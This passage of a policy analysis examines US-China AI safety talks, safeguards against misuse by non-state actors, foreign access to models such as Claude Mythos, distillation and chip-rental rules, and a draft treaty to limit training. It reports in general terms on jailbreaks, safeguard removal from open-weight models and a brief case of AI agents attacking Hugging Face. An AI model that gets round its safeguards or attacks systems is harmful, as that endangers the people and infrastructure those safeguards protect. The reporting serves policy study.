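Export controls on chips are the clearest case, and Greer excluded them in September. Sheehan argues that if China improved its safety practices only in return for chips, it would do the work half-heartedly, and safety requires sustained effort. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise think Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, also wants chips kept separate, but he hopes for safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities.

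China's developers release almost all their models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Beijing would see pressure to stop doing so as an attempt to slow its industry, and the Trump administration encourages open models at home. MacCarthy and Schonander still want experts to discuss how to make such models safer.

Access to American models could help Chinese institutions find and repair flaws in their own software. But Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and industry analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea of such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society notes that American officials can easily interpret this argument as a request for sensitive technology.

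These disputes can still affect the relationship when they are left out of the talks. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. Yet on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. Trump and Xi still met and discussed AI, but a single meeting is weak evidence that talks can withstand new restrictions.

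### Where multilateral work stands

Governments also met in several larger forums in the summer of 2026. The outcomes that Tanner and colleagues describe include no common test for dangerous capabilities and no agreed threshold for acting on one. At their June meeting in Évian, the G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents and adopted a declaration on child safety. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's own framework for AI developers to report on their practices.

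The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and invited all 193 member states along with companies and researchers. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A new UN scientific panel presented its first report at the session but declined to recommend policies, because its co-chairs thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, which is the last session under its current mandate.

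The two leading AI powers are building separate groups. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI has 24 signatories to its non-binding declaration.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024, is the closest multilateral counterpart to an exchange of testing methods. Its members share research and work on common approaches to testing, but China was not a founding member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods. Unless the two efforts are coordinated, American and Chinese experts may develop separate tests for the same risks.

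## How guardrails try to keep models from non-state actors

Bessent said the aim of the May agreement was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xi's offer in September to prevent misuse jointly suggests a similar aim. This appeals to both countries because a criminal group can use AI to shut down hospital computers as easily in Shanghai as in Chicago, and denying that group a model does not change the balance of power between them.

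Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays on this shared interest by two American and two Chinese scholars, and grew out of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese authors, writes that the objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep the most dangerous capabilities from third parties. Kyle Chan adds that the two countries have most of the top models and the largest computing clusters, so they can do more about the problem than anyone else.

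Governments do not fully share an interest in keeping models from non-state actors. In November, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne. Some governments also use criminal hackers, which blurs the line between states and non-state actors. A government that relies on these hackers would lose something by cutting them off.

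A group that cannot build a model can steal one, use one through an ordinary account or download one. Each route needs its own safeguard. Companies that sell synthetic DNA provide a further safeguard against biological weapons.

### Stealing a model

A trained model's parameters, also called weights, are stored in files that a thief can copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would need a powerful server to run the model, but could rent one. The developer could then neither see nor stop what the thief did with it.

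The main defence is ordinary security measures, applied rigorously. A developer can limit which employees and programs may read the model file, encrypt it, restrict how fast data can leave its servers and record every access. Companies already have a commercial reason to do this, and the Seoul commitments include a promise to protect unreleased models.

Agreeing internationally on how to prevent model theft is harder. Triolo, the industry analyst, wants Washington and Beijing to define a red line around it, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the next phase of talks can't achieve this. American companies may fear theft by a foreign government most, so an engineer who explained a company's defences to Chinese officials might be helping the attacker. Each country will probably have to secure its own laboratories.

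### Using an ordinary account

An account is the easiest way to reach a closed model, one that runs only on servers its developer controls. According to Chan, a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform all but the world's best human programmers. But because the developer controls the servers, it can screen users in several ways:

- **Identity checks** tie an account to a real person or organisation. A banned user then cannot simply return under another name, and the developer can give a hospital's security team more freedom than it gives a stranger.
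- **Refusals** block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, is a version of Claude Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology.
- **Misuse monitoring** looks for patterns across many conversations, because a user can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless one at a time.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, set offensive cyber and biology tasks for Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in two other closed models,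 xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers of closed models can at least fix such flaws once someone finds them.

Strict refusals also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed American models to fight back, but the safeguards blocked them. They turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead, as the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Identity checks could ease this problem by letting developers relax the filter for verified defenders. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos relies on the same idea.

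Screening by one company or country leaves a gap, because a user banned by an American company can try a Chinese one. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the United States and China agree on which cyber, chemical and biological requests their models should refuse. He also proposes that they share information about people who tried to misuse a model, including who they might be and examples of what they asked.

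The second proposal is more delicate because an American company's records of a user in Ohio could end up with Chinese security officials, and Chinese companies' records could end up with American ones. Chan thinks even limited information would be useful, so the two sides could begin by sharing methods and leave out names. They could build on their limited past cooperation against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking.

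### Downloading an open-weight model

Open-weight models are harder to keep from non-state actors, because a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the summer of 2026. Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access. Training a model to refuse requests changes the weights themselves, but anyone who has them can often undo that training easily. The developer cannot withdraw the model either, because users may have copied it to private computers anywhere in the world.

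AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around these refusals. Open models are also cheap to run. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

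China's choices matter most here because nearly all its models are open. One exception is Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the research organisation Epoch AI lists as available only through an online service. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper noted in The Wire China in June 2026 that Chinese companies made 41 per cent of the models people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site.

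A developer's last chance to reduce the risk is before release, when it can test the model for dangerous abilities and then publish it, delay it or keep it closed. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

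Z.ai itself chose the two-week period, which is short. Despite its promise in Seoul, the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

Neither the US nor China has filled the gap. The American system for pre-release access reportedly does not yet cover open models, though Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, but Stanford researcher Graham Webster thinks Chinese AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

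### How long restricting access can work

Restricting access to the best closed models solves most of the problem only while open-weight models lag behind them, and that lag is a matter of months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capability at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that the size of the gap depends on whether the test questions are public.

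| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

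The private benchmarks probably measure general capability better, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A single test can mislead in the same way. GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, but it is half a year behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

Restricting a dangerous closed model therefore delays public access to a similar one by between four and ten months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so by this rule an open model of similar ability would appear between August 2026 and February 2027. The estimate is rough, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos, which was one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. After another few months, ordinary consumer hardware may be enough to run such a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found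 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. A user with such a chip does not need to rent a server, so no cloud company can see what they do with the model.

The US government's testing centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model in cyber at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models (CAISI). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that it is already too late to confine powerful cyber capabilities to benign users. AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities.

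How much the delay before open models catch up helps depends on how fast defenders act. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. A few months may help even less against biological weapons, because the human body cannot be patched like software. AISI's and Epoch AI's cyber figures do not measure how far open models trail in biology.

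### Whether the talks should cover open weights

Restricting closed models delays non-state actors by only months, so governments also face the question of whether to agree on anything about open ones. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to joint technical work on securing open models, which they describe as an unsolved problem, and would not press China to restrict these models.

Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, are more ambitious. They call open-weight governance "unusually promising" for US-China cooperation. Both governments promote open models, and a disaster involving one could turn the public against all of them, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment". They also argue that agreements on open models are easier to check because anyone can download and test them. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models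 without needing China's permission, and a Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models.

Loke and Casper would start with a working group of technical and policy experts. If the group worked well, it could develop shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps eventually red lines for closed models.

Their argument about checking has a weakness because outsiders can test an open model only after its release, when nobody can take it back. They could still expose a company that had broken a shared standard, which might make the company more careful next time. But to stop the first dangerous release, somebody has to test the model while it is still closed, and the other government then has to trust the tester or ask for access, as it would with a model that stays closed.

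Both pairs of authors would begin by having experts compare methods, so they disagree mainly about what should follow. A standard is useful only if it sometimes prevents a company from publishing a model, which would deny the model to more than just criminals. Such restrictions would hurt China more than the US, because Chinese companies rely on open models to win users abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from closed ones. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Beijing also values open models because they weaken the effect of US chip controls, and that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other.

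MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that pressure would fail at present. But if talks never produced a standard for releasing models, non-state actors could still get them by the least protected route. A minimum delay might be easier to accept than a ban. Developers could agree to test each powerful model and give defenders early access for a fixed period before publishing it, as Z.ai did on its own for two weeks.

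Delangue told the Security Council that a few companies and countries controlling the technology is a bigger risk than openness. He also thinks AI systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Hugging Face case partly supports Delangue, but a developer could also have helped by giving verified defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions.

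### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some safeguards work no matter which model a person uses. Making a biological weapon takes materials as well as knowledge, and laboratories often buy custom DNA from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they can refuse the order or alert the authorities.

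Neither government would have to limit its AI industry for this. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a "small but genuine possibility" that DNA screening or safeguards on models will become a first point of agreement between the two countries. Michael O'Hanlon, the other American author in the Brookings collection, also supports screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools.

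Screening also has gaps. AI design tools can help researchers create new sequences, as Chan notes, and screening against a list of known dangerous sequences may miss them. A buyer could also look for a supplier that does not screen. O'Hanlon adds that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make other weapons programmes easier to spot, and that countries have never agreed on how to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Cyberattacks have no equivalent bottleneck, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

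### Why two countries may not be enough

Zheng argues that a supplier or model developer in a third country can undo much of what the United States and China agree on. Zheng contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which governments tried to keep from terrorists by tightly controlling materials, policing their own companies and citizens, and maintaining a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no scarce material like enriched uranium to guard, because models, data and computing power are spread across ordinary businesses. Zheng therefore wants the two countries to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations.

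Qi Haotian, the other Chinese author, broadly supports Chan's proposals, provided that cooperation deals with specific dangers, grows in small steps and leaves room for economic development. Qi argues that danger often comes from a combination of factors. For example, an AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily, so helping poorer countries supervise them may prevent more harm than limiting the tool.

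The four authors agree on much, including safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. The Chinese authors are much warier of slowing the spread of the technology itself. Qi opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion", and Zheng opposes comprehensive bans on access to technology. They might accept a rule as narrow as a ban on publishing one dangerous model, but they would not accept a general restriction on open weights.

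Other countries share this concern. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. O'Hanlon has a different reason for doubting that the measures will be enough. He expects them to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another, and even suggests that China and Taiwan should find a formula for coexistence.

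### What a training limit would change

These guardrails delay access to each new level of capability, but none of them stops frontier models from becoming more capable. If open models stay six months behind the best closed ones, a criminal can download a model in December that matches the best closed model from June, and the following year's version will be more dangerous.

A training limit would work at the source, since nobody can steal, rent or download a model that does not exist. It would also cover open and closed models alike, so governments could avoid the argument over which models a company may publish. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low enough to matter. These are Epoch AI's estimates for some open-weight models that developers released in 2025 and early 2026:

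| Open-weight model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (United States) | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Each is more than four times the limit. If the limit had been in force, none of these developers could legally have trained its model at that scale.

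But the limit would come too late for these models and for stronger ones such as GLM-5.3. A government could order websites to delete them, but it could not find every private copy. People could also keep improving them. Loke and Casper cite research showing that a little computing power can be enough to push an open model towards harmful uses in biology or cybersecurity. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than MIRI's lower ceiling for post-training allows, and a criminal would ignore the limit anyway. Monitoring large chip clusters would be unlikely to catch such a small job.

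Closed models that already exist, including Mythos, would also remain. If companies could no longer train anything stronger, those models would stay the most capable for as long as the limit held, and thieves would still have a strong reason to steal them. Even with a training limit, governments would therefore still need good security at AI companies, checks on users and screening of DNA orders.

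## How foreign users are treated

Foreign users are people, companies or governments that use a model or chips supplied from another country. They include, for example, a bank in Shanghai that wants to find security flaws in its own payment software, and the defence ministry of an American ally. Most safeguards against non-state actors such as criminal groups would let both through, because they can prove who they are and have an ordinary reason for asking. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless ordered Anthropic to deny both access to its two newest models.

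The US-China understandings do not cover foreign users. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the May summit, observes that Bessent's focus on non-state actors gave both governments a threat they could agree on. The September texts do not settle whether a Chinese bank may use an American model. Each government decides that on its own, often after a company has already made its own decision.

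### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who connected to a machine running OpenBSD could have crashed it. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, were all American. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

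The programme grew on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join them. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that the additions included Samsung and NATO. Anthropic chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if an attacker broke into it, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

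China's largest banks would easily pass that test, but no Chinese institution is in the programme, and Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. In its April announcement, Anthropic gave a political reason as well as the technical one: the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Anthropic was already excluding Chinese users before Mythos. It has blocked mainland China and Hong Kong since July 2024 and majority Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world since September 2025, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*.

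### Two government orders in June

Trump signed his executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on the day Glasswing expanded. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their strongest models and then work with it to choose which "trusted partners" get them next. The order disclaims any power to require a licence. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, but it does not mention foreign users, so it is unclear from the order whether a German utility could ever be a trusted partner. The details of the framework might have settled this, but according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and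 declined to publish it.

Ten days after the executive order, the government took a much less targeted measure. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

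The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals living there, including Anthropic's own staff. It made no distinction between allies and rivals:

| Person who wants to use Fable 5 | Anthropic's own rules | Order of 12 June |
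|---|---|---|
| American nurse in Ohio | Allowed | No licence needed |
| Canadian engineer on a work visa in Texas | Allowed | Licence needed |
| German official in Berlin | Allowed | Licence needed |
| Chinese bank employee in Shanghai | Barred | Licence needed |
| German engineer at a Chinese-owned firm in Munich | Barred | Licence needed |

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

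The legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to require a licence for all foreigners. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called this use of export law unprecedented. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

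Anthropic's later tests weakened the case for the order. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order kept a German hospital from getting help that a Chinese company was already offering. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, they complained that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders".

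### How access came back, and who has it now

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption reportedly covered around 100 organisations, all in the United States, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the entire order. He said in a statement, reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 no longer required a licence.

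Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Mythos 5 did not return as widely. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, both American and foreign. Two weeks after Lutnick's withdrawal, MacCarthy and Schonander still described Mythos 5 as open only to approved users in the United States. The licence requirement had gone, but Anthropic still consulted the government before letting foreign partners back in, and those partners could not appeal against the consultation. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request in the same weeks.

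Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its strongest models with fewer filters. These models include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5. Glasswing members are moving to the level called Specialized Access. A security team at an allied ministry can therefore now apply, although Anthropic decides who qualifies. The bank in Shanghai is in the same position as in March, because the June settlement did not change Anthropic's own ban on Chinese users.

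### Distillation

Distillation gives American officials another reason to worry about who uses a model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model on them so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer can do this with an ordinary account, without stealing the weights. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and others forbid customers to build competing models this way.

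In a memorandum before the May summit, the White House accused actors, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the six extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got round the ban on Chinese users with shared subscriptions and "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin.

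According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about three days in June and then again from July, and Kimi K3 was out by early August. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used Fable 5 to improve its own model within weeks, although Anthropic's rules had barred Moonshot from the start.

The non-binding advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. The last measure could hurt innocent users. If a company mistook a Brazilian hospital's bulk scan of its own code for distillation, the hospital would get worse answers without knowing it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which can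 be used to draw out a model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist over distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. This is true of the technique but doesn't address the charge about false accounts. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

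### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies can't freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in places such as Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing limits on shipments.

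The rule requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also applies if the customer's parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Singaporean company.

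Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over five weeks. A Chinese company that rented 400 H100s from a data centre with no other Chinese customers would stay under the threshold and still reach the treaty's ceiling in about ten weeks.

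Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Many users in those five countries have no connection with China, and this is the part of the rule that will affect them most.

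The same document removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration wrote in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The United States now has a detailed public rule on which foreigners may rent its chips, but no such rule on who may use its models.

### Chinese controls

On 8 July a government-run Chinese database warned that several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "backdoor" that could send users' location and identity abroad without their consent. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that the notice told users to uninstall those versions or update them. Anthropic replied that the code was meant to catch prohibited users, unauthorised resellers and people copying its models. The more closely an American company watches for Chinese users, the more its product looks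 like spyware to Chinese officials, so each government's complaint reinforces the other's.

The notice was only advisory, but Alibaba barred its staff from using any Anthropic products starting 10 July. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities had tacitly tolerated researchers' use of American models through foreign proxies, and he expects a wider crackdown.

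China has also considered restricting foreign access to its top models. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed the idea with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai during a month of meetings, as The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) recounts. No ban had followed by August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. A ban would also affect American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, which use Chinese open models. Washington has not settled its own policy on these models either. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the August framework relies on voluntary cooperation, which Chinese developers have little reason to offer.

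### Whether defenders abroad should have the best models

Anthropic makes the broadest case for access. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, and in June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. Foreign organisations, such as power companies in Kenya, will face the same attackers as American ones. Others object to refusing access on commercial grounds. Lo (2026) argues in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting off non-Americans only draws attention to China's open models, and MacCarthy thinks that other countries will not give up Chinese alternatives now that they have seen that Washington has a "kill switch".

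The argument against foreign access is that a model that can find software flaws for the owner to fix can find them equally well for an attacker. The bank in Shanghai might use Mythos as it promised, but the Chinese state could ask it for its login, or for a list of flaws in software that American banks also use, and Anthropic would be unlikely to notice. A rival could also use distillation to train its own model on Mythos's answers, even when the questions look honest.

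Foreign users get some of the benefit even without access. When a Glasswing partner repairs the Linux kernel, a bank in Shanghai can install the same update as everyone else, but the update doesn't repair the bank's own payment software.

The case for giving allies access is much stronger than the case against it. Their hospitals and ministries run software that Americans depend on, and a company can vet them one by one, as Glasswing did. The June order discarded that vetting and put NATO in the same category as Chinese military intelligence. Giving Chinese institutions Mythos itself carries a real risk, and refusing to do so is defensible for now. But refusing achieves less each month, because a Chinese bank can freely download open models that trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

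### Why the talks leave access out

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access off the agenda because the idea is so unpopular in Washington. Any American official who offered it would have to defend it to a Congress that is trying to tighten chip controls, and the distillation dispute has made Chinese requests look even more suspicious. Both governments can promise to keep models from terrorists without changing how they treat each other's companies, but a promise about foreign users would change that treatment.

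The separation between chip restrictions and safety talks looks weaker than it is on paper because the Treasury is involved in both. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so Chinese negotiators were discussing shared safety with the head of the department that had just restricted their companies' computing power.

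MacCarthy proposes basing access on the model's safety rather than the user's nationality. A neutral body would set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, auditors would test every model against them, and American websites and cloud companies would host foreign open models only if the models passed. This could keep safe Chinese models available to Americans. It would help the bank in Shanghai less, because Mythos is dangerous if misused even when it works perfectly, and the dispute is over which users can be trusted with it.

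### Where a training limit would draw the line

MIRI's draft treaty would mostly distinguish between countries that have joined and those that haven't, rather than between permitted and prohibited users of a model. Existing models could stay in use, and inspectors would monitor large groups of chips wherever they were. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia and an American one in Texas would face the same ceiling and checks, provided that all three countries had signed. The November chip rule instead applies according to where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, regardless of what the customer is computing.

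The sharpest distinction would be between signatories and all other countries. A country outside the treaty could train models that members had agreed not to train, so members would have strong reasons to deny it advanced chips, even if it was an ally. The draft's main offer to a country that joined late is the same terms as other members. It could keep using existing models and obtain chips for monitored data centres if it accepted the limit on training and the inspections. This would considerably benefit a country such as Brazil, which now needs an American licence for advanced chips and has no frontier developer that the limit would hold back.

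Anthropic could still refuse to serve the bank in Shanghai after both governments had signed, because a limit on training does not oblige a company to serve anyone. It might have less reason to refuse, since a Chinese developer that distilled Mythos would still have to keep its own training under the ceiling. But the danger that the bank, or the state behind it, might use Mythos to attack somebody would not change.

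## How a binding limit on training would work

The fullest design for a binding limit on training is MIRI's draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives its full text with a commentary on each article. The central rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Most of the other articles are meant to stop companies from getting around that rule with hidden chips or better training methods.

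### One training run under the draft

Suppose Canada has joined the treaty, and a company in Toronto wants to train a language model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training run takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the ceiling.

| Size of the run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
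| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

Before a training run starts, the company must report it to the treaty's expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, with an estimate of the FLOP it will use. The company must also give the agency's staff access to all its training code and data. Because the data may contain medical records or trade secrets, staff can read it only under supervision and with a log of what they open. If the company holds too much back, the agency can refuse the run.

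Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre. Both sides must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, so the company can't try a better training method even though its model is under the limit.

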